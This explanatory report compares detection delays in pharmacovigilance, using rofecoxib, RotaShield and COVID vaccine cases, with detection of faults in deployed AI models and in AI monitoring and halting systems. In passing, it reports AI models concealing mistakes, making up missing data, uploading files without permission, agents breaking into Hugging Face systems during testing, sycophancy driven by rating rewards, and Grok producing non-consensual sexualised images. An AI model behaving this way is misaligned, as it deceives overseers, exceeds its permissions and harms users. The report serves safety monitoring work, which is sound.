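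OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps. More runs of the old tests would probably not have helped, because people found the failures only when they gave the model long, real work.

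An operator can also create the rare conditions on purpose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing, a form of stress test, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during use. In the example, running and fully checking 3,000 long tasks before the new feature's launch would rule out rates above one in 1,000, while ordinary traffic would take about two years to supply that much evidence. If a fault depends on something nobody has thought of, such as a change in another company's software, the operator can only keep monitoring after the window has closed.

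People sometimes notice misbehaviour that automated systems miss, but published accounts rarely show who noticed first. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe cases in which OpenAI's models concealed mistakes, made up missing data or uploaded files to public websites without permission. OpenAI blamed the incidents partly on lacking sufficient controls to catch them and partly on models improving faster than it expected. The earliest incident happened about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it, so detection took at most that long and may have been much faster. Fried and Sabin do not report whether a person or a monitor found it. When OpenAI disclosed the incidents, it also announced a procedure that lets any employee refer a suspected case to its safety and alignment teams.

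## What does drug and vaccine surveillance show about delay?

For about sixty years, drug regulators have relied mainly on people to notice and report harm from medicines. A doctor, patient or manufacturer who suspects a side effect sends a "spontaneous report" to a national database, and the World Health Organization pools reports from more than 100 countries in VigiBase. These reports, and the faster systems regulators have added since the 1990s, give medicine a far longer record of delays in detecting harm than AI has.

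### Reports without a count of users

These databases hold no record of the people who took a drug and stayed well, so analysts cannot work out how often a side effect occurs. They look instead for disproportionality, which means that a reaction makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. One measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides that share by the corresponding share for all other drugs. Suppose a database holds these reports:

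| | Liver failure | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the new drug's reports and 0.5% of reports for other drugs, so the ratio is 4. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) counts a reaction as a signal when the ratio is above 2, there are at least three reports of it, and the chi-squared statistic is above 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. It is about 22 in this example, so the new drug meets all three conditions.

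A modest rise in a common illness will not pass this test, however many reports arrive. If a drug makes heart attacks 40% more common, and doctors report them as readily as they do for other drugs, the ratio will be only about 1.4.

Hashiguchi and colleagues applied three such measures to reports that the FDA received between 2002 and 2009, for six drugs with one side effect each. The signal took 2 to 10 months when the side effect was on the drug's label at launch, and 18 to 44 months when it was not. Late reporting accounts for much of the difference. For the unlisted side effects, the FDA received reports a median of 173 to 328 days after the illness began, depending on the drug. After the FDA issued a public warning, the median fell to between 16 and 87 days.

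If every report had arrived within 15 days, the signal linking the diabetes drug exenatide to pancreatitis would have appeared roughly three years earlier. It actually appeared after the FDA's first warning, which may have prompted many of the reports that produced it. The unlisted side effects studied had all received wide press coverage, so delays could be even longer for lesser-known drugs.

### From the first report to withdrawal

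*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the side effect to the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For medicines launched after 1960, the median was three years, but a quarter of those medicines took eight years or more.

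First reports of harm have come sooner for newer medicines, but withdrawal did not follow any faster when the report came early. The years between report and withdrawal usually did not produce stronger studies either. In 71% of cases, the best evidence available before withdrawal was still individual case reports.

Reported deaths did not always speed up withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), an earlier paper by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, covers 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. This delay had not shortened in six decades.

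These intervals combine the time taken to detect a problem with the time taken to respond to it, because a single report is rarely enough to count as a signal. The two studies include only medicines that were eventually withdrawn, so they don't show how often regulators waited and turned out to be right. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country, which suggests that regulators often disagreed about the same evidence.

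### Rofecoxib

Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in May 1999 and withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. In *Failing the Public Health*, the cardiologist Eric Topol (2004) blames both Merck and the FDA, and argues that they could have prevented the disaster by heeding the warning signs.

The first strong evidence of harm from rofecoxib came from a clinical trial called VIGOR, whose results reached the FDA in June 2000. About 0.5% of patients taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The second explanation prevailed at first,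 and rofecoxib's label carried no warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002.

A placebo-controlled trial, APPROVe, finally confirmed that rofecoxib raised cardiovascular risk. According to Karha and Topol, the trial tested for three years whether the drug prevented colon polyps in 2,600 patients with no history of heart disease. They write that the excess of cardiovascular events should not have surprised anyone. When researchers later pooled Merck's trials, they found that the data available by June 2001 already showed a 35% higher risk of a cardiovascular event or death, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. Three more years of data raised that figure only to 43%.

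If VIGOR counts as the signal, detection took 13 months and the response took another 51. Most of the exposure occurred during those 51 months. US pharmacies dispensed about 107 million rofecoxib prescriptions, 76% of them in 2001 or later, according to the yearly figures in *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007). The label warning had a modest effect at best, as prescriptions fell from 25 million in the peak year of 2001 to 20 million in 2003.

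Spontaneous reports contributed almost nothing to detecting rofecoxib's heart attack risk. Patadia and colleagues found that VigiBase received its first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected cause at the end of 2003, and that such reports became disproportionate only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. By 2010 there were 2,422 reports, 93% of them about heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal. Doctors had little reason to suspect a painkiller at the time. Heart disease is a leading cause of death in the United States, and Berman (2021) points out that such a common event is harder to connect to one drug than a rare event is.

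### How early health records could have revealed the risk

In active surveillance, analysts search health records instead of waiting for reports. Several teams have used old records to test how soon this would have exposed rofecoxib's heart-attack risk. Brownstein and colleagues ran a CUSUM on monthly heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, without data on which patients took the drug. Patadia and colleagues compared people's heart-attack rates on and off rofecoxib in European databases covering 30 million people. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied MaxSPRT to old data from nine US health plans, looking for five known drug harms. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, a review of such methods, reports that the plans had about eight million members and lists rofecoxib among the drugs tested.

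In a 2026 British study, Moslemzadeh and colleagues used two methods to analyse the records of people who had taken rofecoxib. A nested case–control design compared 3,218 patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar patients who did not, to see which group was more likely to be taking rofecoxib at the time. A case-crossover design compared each affected patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with their use in earlier three-month periods.

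| Records | Method | First signal |
|---|---|---|
| Boston hospitals (Brownstein and colleagues) | CUSUM on all heart-attack admissions | 8 months after launch |
| European databases (Patadia and colleagues) | Heart-attack rates on and off the drug | 14 to 16 months |
| US health plans (*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*) | MaxSPRT | 13 to 39 months, for four of the five harms |
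| Danish registers (described by Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | Case-time-control; cohort | 1.5 years; 3.5 years |
| British general practice (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | Case-crossover; nested case–control | 2 years; 3 years |

The earliest signals are the least convincing. Brownstein and colleagues set their threshold to allow one false alarm every 50 months, or about a one in five chance of a false alarm in any given year. The heart-attack rate at the two hospitals had also risen between 1997 and 1998, before rofecoxib or its close relative celecoxib was on sale. A lasting rise began only in November 2000. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. They also estimate that getting access to the data could have added a delay of six months to a year.

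Early signals also exaggerated the danger. In the European data the estimated risk peaked at 4.8 times the normal rate and later settled at about double. In the British case-crossover analysis it was 3.9 times after two years but 1.8 over the whole period. With little data, only a large estimate can cross the threshold, so the first one to do so is often too high. (Growing use of the drug can also inflate a case-crossover estimate.)

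The case–control analysis shows the opposite problem. It estimated a 48% higher risk after two years and 46% after three, but didn't have enough data to rule out chance until the third year. A larger database would probably have revealed the same risk sooner.

All these researchers knew which drug and illness to examine. A live system would have had to monitor many combinations of drugs and illnesses, and either accept more false alarms or set stricter thresholds.

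### Weekly tests for vaccines

Regulators acted much faster on the first US rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, which came into use in late 1998. By July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of an infant's bowel slides into another, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to suspend use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose, according to Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*. Later studies found the risk of intussusception was more than 20 times higher than normal between 3 and 14 days after vaccination.

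The RotaShield and rofecoxib cases led US agencies to look for faster ways to detect harm. The CDC already ran the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations to later diagnoses and grew to cover more than nine million members of ten health plans. In 2005 the CDC began using it to check the safety of new vaccines in near real time, based on a small weekly table of vaccinations and illnesses from each plan.

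Davis, who helped to build the system, describes how its early trial runs went wrong. On old data, a new whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, although earlier trials of the vaccines had found the reverse. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures in the meantime, and once the analysts allowed for this trend, the new vaccine appeared safer. In another case, a test set to detect a doubled risk and a test set to detect a 20% rise gave opposite results for the same vaccine. That problem led the team to develop MaxSPRT, which does not require analysts to choose the size of the increase to test for.

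Over three years the system produced ten signals. One led to a change in national vaccine policy, and the other nine had causes such as data errors or changes in diagnostic coding. Investigators dismissed most of the nine fairly quickly, so the false alarms from a sensitive system were manageable.

Finding no signal was sometimes useful too. In 2005 doctors reported a cluster of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine. The Datalink showed no increase, and vaccination continued while researchers planned a larger study. Too few people had been vaccinated by then for the data to rule out a small increase.

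South Korea had no such system when it began COVID-19 vaccination in February 2021. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed what monthly tests would have shown among more than 43 million recipients. For myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, the first signal after mRNA vaccines would have come on 30 September 2021. The Korean authorities announced a causal link five and a half months later, on 14 March 2022. For protein-based vaccines, the signal would have come on 30 June 2022, six months before the official announcement.

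Part of that lead might have disappeared in practice. Jeong and colleagues note that insurance claims can take three months to become available, and sometimes more than six. Reports from abroad had also made Korean doctors alert to myocarditis, so they may have diagnosed it more readily, strengthening the signal. The tests raised no signal for heart attacks or for colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition that the researchers included because nobody links it to vaccination.

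### Why a few cases can be enough

On 13 April 2021, about six weeks after the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, the FDA and CDC recommended pausing its use. People had received more than 6.8 million doses, and six recipients, fewer than one per million doses, had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low platelet count. In the APPROVe trial, rofecoxib caused 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. By these figures, rofecoxib's rate of harm was roughly 18,000 times higher than the vaccine's, yet it stayed on sale for more than five years.

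The difference depends on how many cases would have occurred anyway. In the Korean data, three cases of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) among people aged 40 to 64 were enough for a signal after about 80,000 first doses of mRNA vaccine. Only 0.07 cases were expected from the background rate, and chance would produce three or more in about one in 18,000 such samples. For myocarditis in the same age group, where the risk roughly doubled, the signal came only after 47 cases, against about 22 expected.

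Heart attacks are about forty times as common as myocarditis at that age. Over the same follow-up time, the background rate alone would give about 950 heart attacks, and by the sample-size formula given earlier, an excess of fewer than about 100 would be hard to detect. A very rare illness is almost like an AI fault with no baseline, while a modest rise in heart attacks is like a small increase in a fault with a high baseline.

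A distinctive illness also prompts doctors to look for a cause, especially when it appears within days of an injection. In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025), Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, all employees of the vaccine maker Pfizer, reviewed 18 studies that used rapid sequential testing. All 18 concerned vaccines, and the reviewers give two reasons for this. Vaccination is a brief exposure whose acute side effects usually appear within a known period, and millions of healthy people may receive the same vaccine within a short time. These advantages don't apply to a medicine that causes kidney damage after years of use.

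Signals based on so few cases are fragile, though. If a signal rests on two cases, one wrong diagnosis removes half the evidence. Two of the Korean signals for anaphylaxis, one of them based on two cases, disappeared when Jeong and colleagues adjusted for seasonal changes in the background rate.

### Late and revised records

Tests that run weekly may use data that is much more than a week old. Gandhi and colleagues report that some studies in the Vaccine Safety Datalink waited 12 weeks for records to arrive before testing them, because researchers commonly wait until the data are at least 90% complete. During the pandemic, researchers adjusted for the missing records instead to avoid this delay.

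Jeong and colleagues corrected for late claims by lowering the number of cases they expected. Suppose the background rate predicts ten cases in a month, but only 40% of a month's claims usually arrive by the date of the test. The analyst then expects four cases by that date. If six have arrived, the count is 50% above expectation, but without the correction it would appear to be 40% below. The correction depends on claims arriving at their usual speed. If hospitals began to file them faster, it would produce false alarms.

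Records can also change after a test has used them. A doctor may revise a diagnosis, or an auditor may reject it. Many surveillance programmes avoid the problem by freezing the data at each test, even if later corrections show that the data were wrong. Silva and Maro's thresholds instead allow for a set number of such corrections. They simulated a test that compared two groups and was meant to have a 5% risk of a false alarm. Ignoring corrections raised that risk to 6.8% when one case really belonged to the comparison group and to 18.2% when three did.

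Thresholds that allowed for three misplaced cases brought the risk of a false signal back to about 4%, but they also delayed true signals. When the expected errors never occurred, the test needed an average of 78 cases instead of 53 to detect a doubled risk. In a test against a known background rate, where the only errors were cases that later proved false, the same allowance raised the average from 16 cases to 23.

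Silva and Maro also give a real example from nine data sites, in which the product was already known to cause the illness. At the first test, 16 of the 20 cases were in the group that had received the product, exactly enough for a signal. Allowing for one error would have raised the threshold to 17 and delayed a correct alarm until a later test.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

An AI operator can avoid several of these delays. Its logs record each conversation as it happens, so it doesn't have to wait 12 weeks for claims, and it can also count the conversations in which nothing went wrong. It can split traffic randomly between an old model and a new one, which removes the differences between users that complicate most studies of health records.

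Rofecoxib remained on sale for more than four years while Merck and the FDA had evidence of harm. The mechanics of withdrawal did not cause this delay, since the excess of heart attacks at the Boston hospitals vanished within a month of the drug's withdrawal. Annual sales had passed $2.5 billion. An AI company deciding whether to withdraw a popular model on ambiguous evidence could hesitate for similar reasons. It can usually return to an earlier model within hours, but that would not help until it had decided to do so.

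Frequent updates make slow faults harder to find. Rofecoxib's chemical makeup stayed the same while it was on the market, and analysts of the British records still needed two or three years of data to detect its harm. In the running example, the false claims about saved files took about 110 days to detect against a baseline of one flag in 10,000. A company that changes the model's instructions every month will never have 110 days of strictly comparable data. It can still pool data across versions, but only if the fault persists and the baseline stays the same after each change.

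AI operators also lack medicine's ready-made outcomes. A heart attack has an accepted definition that predates any new drug, and doctors record it in order to treat the patient. No one routinely records what went wrong in a conversation with an AI model. The Korean researchers tested only three conditions besides their control, and an AI operator can't count false claims about saved files, for example, until it has thought to define them.

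Disproportionality could help here, because it can screen every subject that users complain about. Suppose 12 of 1,000 complaints about a new model mention missing files, compared with 100 of 50,000 about earlier models. The shares are 1.2% and 0.2%, a ratio of 6. If a more prominent feedback button doubled complaints of every kind, the number about missing files would double but the ratio would stay the same. A news story about lost files would raise both the number and the ratio, just as publicity about rofecoxib brought many reports of old heart attacks into VigiBase.

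AI operators also have poorer data on background rates. Jeong and colleagues could take theirs from insurance claims for the whole population in 2018 and 2019. An AI operator usually has only the previous model to compare with, and if that model could not save files, there is no earlier rate of false claims about saving them. A better grader can also distort the comparison, as the health plans' improved recording of seizures did. But the operator can run the new grader on stored conversations from the old model, while the health plans could not go back and record seizures they had missed.

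## How long has detection taken in deployed AI systems?

AI companies have published far fewer case histories than drug regulators, but several of these histories include enough dates to separate detection latency from response lag. None of these companies published a threshold set in advance, so the best available date for the signal is the day the company recognised that something was wrong.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

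OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

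Detection therefore took three days. A partial correction followed within hours, and a full one after about two days. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If only one in 1,000 of them encountered the fault during those five days, it reached half a million people.

Some expert testers had told OpenAI before launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in a randomised comparison seemed to like it, so the company released it.

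A longer comparison would probably not have caught the fault. OpenAI judged the new version partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update's training had also rewarded the model for good ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the flattery worse. Users' preference for agreeable answers therefore helped to cause the fault and also counted in the model's favour during the test, so more data would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy at the time.

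OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision and promised to give testers' judgements more weight. How much weight they deserve depends on how often testers are uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, which one case can't show. If testers are uneasy about most updates, their doubts are weak evidence of a problem.

### Complaints that looked like normal variation

Anthropic took much longer, about four weeks, to recognise a fault in its model Claude Sonnet 4. A bug began to degrade a small percentage of the model's answers on 5 August 2025, and the share grew from 29 August, according to the incident notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). The cause was a routing error. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic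 opened an incident in the first week of September and had fixed the error by the 4th, so the response took a few days at most.

The routing error ran for 24 days at its lower rate, then for less than a week at the higher one. This is roughly what the formulas for a fault with a baseline predict, since a tenfold increase in a small excess cuts detection time to about a hundredth.

Of two other faults, one corrupted the output of several models from 25 August, and the other, in a compiler, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Users complained during August, but the faults had different symptoms on different hardware, and Anthropic found that the reports "didn't point to any single cause". The company credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs. It also admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic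 explains recent Claude quality drop*.

It can also be uncertain when a fault was fixed. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had resolved two of the faults, but three days later it found that the second also affected an older model, Opus 3.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to three separate changes. Engineers made one of them on 26 March 2026, intending to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

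The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. Staff using a different version can go weeks without meeting the conditions that trigger a fault.

In another of the changes, on 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Because of the complaints, Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction on 20 April. A drop that small is easy to miss because detecting it reliably takes many tasks. If a change reduces the share of tasks a model solves from 70% to 67%, the required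 number is about 3,700 with each version, by the rule of thumb for comparing two groups.

Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, before either of these faults existed. A new fault can easily go unrecognised during such an investigation, because complaints about it look like the earlier ones.

### Problems that companies could see before they corrected them

In other cases, most of the delay came after the problem was visible. In the earliest of the three Claude Code changes, on 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model thinks, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results at the lower setting, and users soon complained. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find and change, but most people kept the default. It reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days.

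The case with the largest published count of harmful outputs involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which posts images publicly on the social network X. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and many users then asked Grok to remove the clothing from photographs of women and children. Grok made more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to a press article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The harm formula's assumption of constant exposure does not hold here, because exposure grew fourteenfold.

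On 9 January xAI limited editing existing images to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The restrictions followed widespread harm and public outcry, according to the OECD incident entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

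The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* compares two outside estimates of the harm. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days, including about 23,000 that probably showed children. The Center used an AI tool to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and found that 65% were sexualised.

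With a random sample of that size, chance would change the total by only about 30,000 images either way. Definitions and the tool's accuracy affect the total much more. Engadget notes that the campaign group did not look at users' requests, so its total includes images that Grok made from text alone, without a photograph of a real person. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so it could be a fifth too high or too low by chance.

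Even by the lower estimate, about 40% of Grok's images were sexualised, so anyone who looked at ten at random had a 99% chance of seeing at least one sexualised image. It isn't clear when xAI recognised the problem, but the images were public from the start, so most of the nine days before the first restriction was probably a delay in responding rather than in detection. The New York Times's estimate implies that Grok produced about 200,000 sexualised images on each of those days. X's head of product reported record engagement during this period but did not mention the images.

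A slow response makes more sense when a fault does little harm. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company checked GPT-5.1's verbal habits in November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. It found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1's launch. The increase did not seem alarming, so the company left it alone.

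After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, mentions of goblins became even more common, and OpenAI investigated again. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per reply as in other replies. A training reward for that personality had favoured words for creatures. Splitting the November data by personality might have pointed to the cause four months earlier.

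OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March and removed the reward from later training. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction not to mention them in its programming tool. The response lag for a fault that comes from training can extend into the next model.

OpenAI also had early warnings before its models broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident arose in internal training and evaluation, not in public use. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a team at OpenAI saw signs of trouble about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI discovered the breach in July, one to two months after the first signs, and has acknowledged that some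 of the warnings could have led to an earlier response.

### The intervals compared

The table counts the signal from the day the company recognised the problem, even if someone had warned it earlier.

| Fault | Began | First warning | Signal | Corrected | Detection latency | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24 April 2025 | Before launch, from testers | 27 April | Partly 27 April, fully 29 April | 3 days | Hours (partial), 2 days (full) |
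| Claude: routing error | 5 August 2025 | August, from users | First week of September | 4 September | About 4 weeks | A few days at most |
| ChatGPT: goblins | By November 2025 | November, from users and staff | November | Partly in mid-March 2026 | Unknown | About 4 months |
| Grok: sexualised images | 31 December 2025 | Almost at once, from public posts | Unknown | Partly 9 January, further 14 January | Unknown, probably short | Up to 9 days (first restriction), 14 days (second) |
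| Claude Code: less thinking | 4 March 2026 | Soon after, from users | March | 7 April | Short | About a month |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Undated, from users | Unknown | 10 April | Unknown | Unknown (15 days in all) |
| Claude Code: word limits | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April, from an evaluation | By 20 April | 20 April | Up to 4 days | Short |
| Hugging Face incident (internal testing) | First signs in late May 2026 | Late May, from staff | July | – | 1 to 2 months | – |

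Several of these intervals depend on what counts as a signal. If OpenAI's testers gave the signal for GPT-4o, detection took no time and all five days were response lag. The interval for Claude likewise depends on whether the August complaints count, although they were weaker evidence because users of any popular product complain every week. Anyone who opened X could plainly see the evidence about Grok.

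In public use, people usually noticed the fault first. The evaluation that exposed the word limits is an exception, but Anthropic ran it only because users were already complaining.

Where the rates are known, these faults were also far more common than the ones in the earlier calculations. At its peak, the routing error in Claude affected a share of requests 32,000 times the share of conversations with a false claim about a saved file. Even if a fault occurred in only one of every 1,000 conversations, the grader in the example service would correctly flag 400 conversations a day, provided it was set up to detect that fault. Sampling error can't explain a delay of weeks at such rates. The companies either had no measure of the fault or did not act on what they saw. The formulas for detection latency therefore give close to the minimum time, which assumes that the operator has already defined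 the fault, measures it and acts when the evidence crosses the threshold.

### How quickly laboratories can review and stop a model

OpenAI has published much shorter times for its internal systems. In March 2026 it reported that it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents and reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, set two further targets. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The halting system that OpenAI described in November can stop the output within 35 seconds of that decision. If everything works as planned, the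 activity stops about an hour after the monitoring system surfaces it.

None of these figures measures how long it takes to notice a new kind of fault. The 30-minute review starts when a session ends, and it catches a fault only if the monitor recognises it. A monitor that looks for the wrong things could read every session within half an hour and still miss a fault for months. The tests that OpenAI first ran on its model for long-running tasks had the same weakness.

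The 35 seconds start even later. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI had an alert and people on call to deal with it, but they decided to let the evaluation continue. A faster halt would not have changed that decision.

For a rare fault that the monitor does recognise, coverage matters more than review speed. In the running example, the grader's first true flag comes after 12 hours and 25 false claims about saved files. During a half-hour review, the service would make about one more false claim. If the grader read 99.9% of conversations with the same sensitivity, the first true flag would come after about 36 minutes and only one or two false claims. OpenAI's near-complete coverage of its coding agents is therefore more useful against rare faults than its half-hour limit on review.

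Halting a model is also easier in research than in public use, because engineers can leave a research job stopped, while a public service needs another model to take over. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to the earlier GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It designed the halting system it uses in research to stop model output if the halting system itself fails. A public service built the same way would go down whenever its halting system failed.

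### Which cases are missing from the record

A table of known incidents leaves out every fault that nobody has found yet, and those that take longest to detect are the most likely to be missing. Suppose 100 faults begin at an even pace over a year, and half take a week to detect while the other half take ten months. A table compiled on the last day of the year would include 49 of the first group but only about eight of the second. The average detection time in the table would be about seven weeks, although the true average is about five months.

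Faults without a clear starting date are also hard to include. Anthropic traced its bugs to particular software changes, but OpenAI says the goblins may have appeared before GPT-5.1.

Companies choose which detected faults to publish. They have more reason to write about a fault that thousands of customers have complained about than one that a monitor caught within an hour. This probably makes detection look slower than it is and overstates the share of faults that users discover. Undetected faults are also missing from the record, which makes detection look faster, but nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

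One incident disclosed in September 2026 may have gone undetected for longer than any in the table. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six reports of behaviour "observed in the last six months", but the oldest of the incidents that Fried and Sabin described had happened about eleven months before the disclosures. If "observed" means first noticed, that incident went undetected for about five months or more. OpenAI may have used the word loosely, though.

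Companies can find some of the missing cases by searching old records. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Sabin reports, Anthropic and Meta both announced that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic began reviewing its past evaluations on 23 July 2026 and identified its incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months before anyone looked for it.

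## How large should each stage of a rollout be, and how long should it last?

An operator can limit the harm from a fault it has not yet found by giving a new model to a small share of users first. In a staged release, the operator increases that share in steps and returns everyone to the old version if something goes wrong. The practice is common for ordinary software. Apple's App Store can spread an update over seven days on a fixed schedule, and Google offers app developers a similar option with more freedom over the timing (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023, *Balancing Risk and Reward*).

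The early stages are often canary tests. The operator gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares them with a second random group, the control group, which keeps the old version. Because both groups use the service at the same time, a difference between them that is too large to be chance almost certainly comes from the new version.

### How Netflix stops a faulty release

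*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes canary tests of the Netflix app. The tests compare measures such as play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the film. Many earlier systems compared only the average delay, but these tests compare the whole distribution, because a new version can lengthen the longest waits without changing the average. Most of those waits affect people with slow connections, who are already more likely to cancel.

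As the data arrive, the system estimates what share of films in each group started within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every possible delay. Each estimate has a margin of error that stays valid however often anyone looks, as in the anytime-valid tests described earlier. If the two groups' margins stop overlapping at any delay and the new version is slower, the test ends and the system alerts the developers. The test also ends, and the new version passes, once the margins are narrow enough to show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developers chose beforehand. Without this second rule, the test of a version with no problems would usually never end.

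In one case the new version made films start more slowly, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. The slowdown was small. Data from the first 100 seconds put the increase in the median delay at between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another case a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device. The system detected the problem in 11 seconds by comparing the gaps between successful starts, which were longer in the group with the new version. Netflix's previous method, which relied on tests designed to be used only once, would have needed 30 minutes or more.

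The test is this fast only because so many films start on Netflix every second. Lindon and colleagues note that it takes longer when events are scarce, such as play starts on a rarely used device, and flags for AI misbehaviour are scarcer still. Suppose a grader flags 50 conversations a day in the control group and 100 a day in an equally large group with the new model. By the formula for Netflix's margins, the test would need about 400 control-group flags, or eight days of data, to detect this doubling. The CUSUM described earlier would need about one day, but it requires a known baseline and a good model of how flags arrive. For slow counts, Lindon and colleagues suggest testing each group's share of all events, because that comparison stays valid when usage varies during the day.

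### Why slower detection can mean less harm

If one confirmed case is enough to raise the alarm and the response takes two days, releasing the new model to everyone at once leads to about 125 false claims about saved files. Of these, 25 occur before one is caught, which takes half a day on average, and the other 100 occur during the response.

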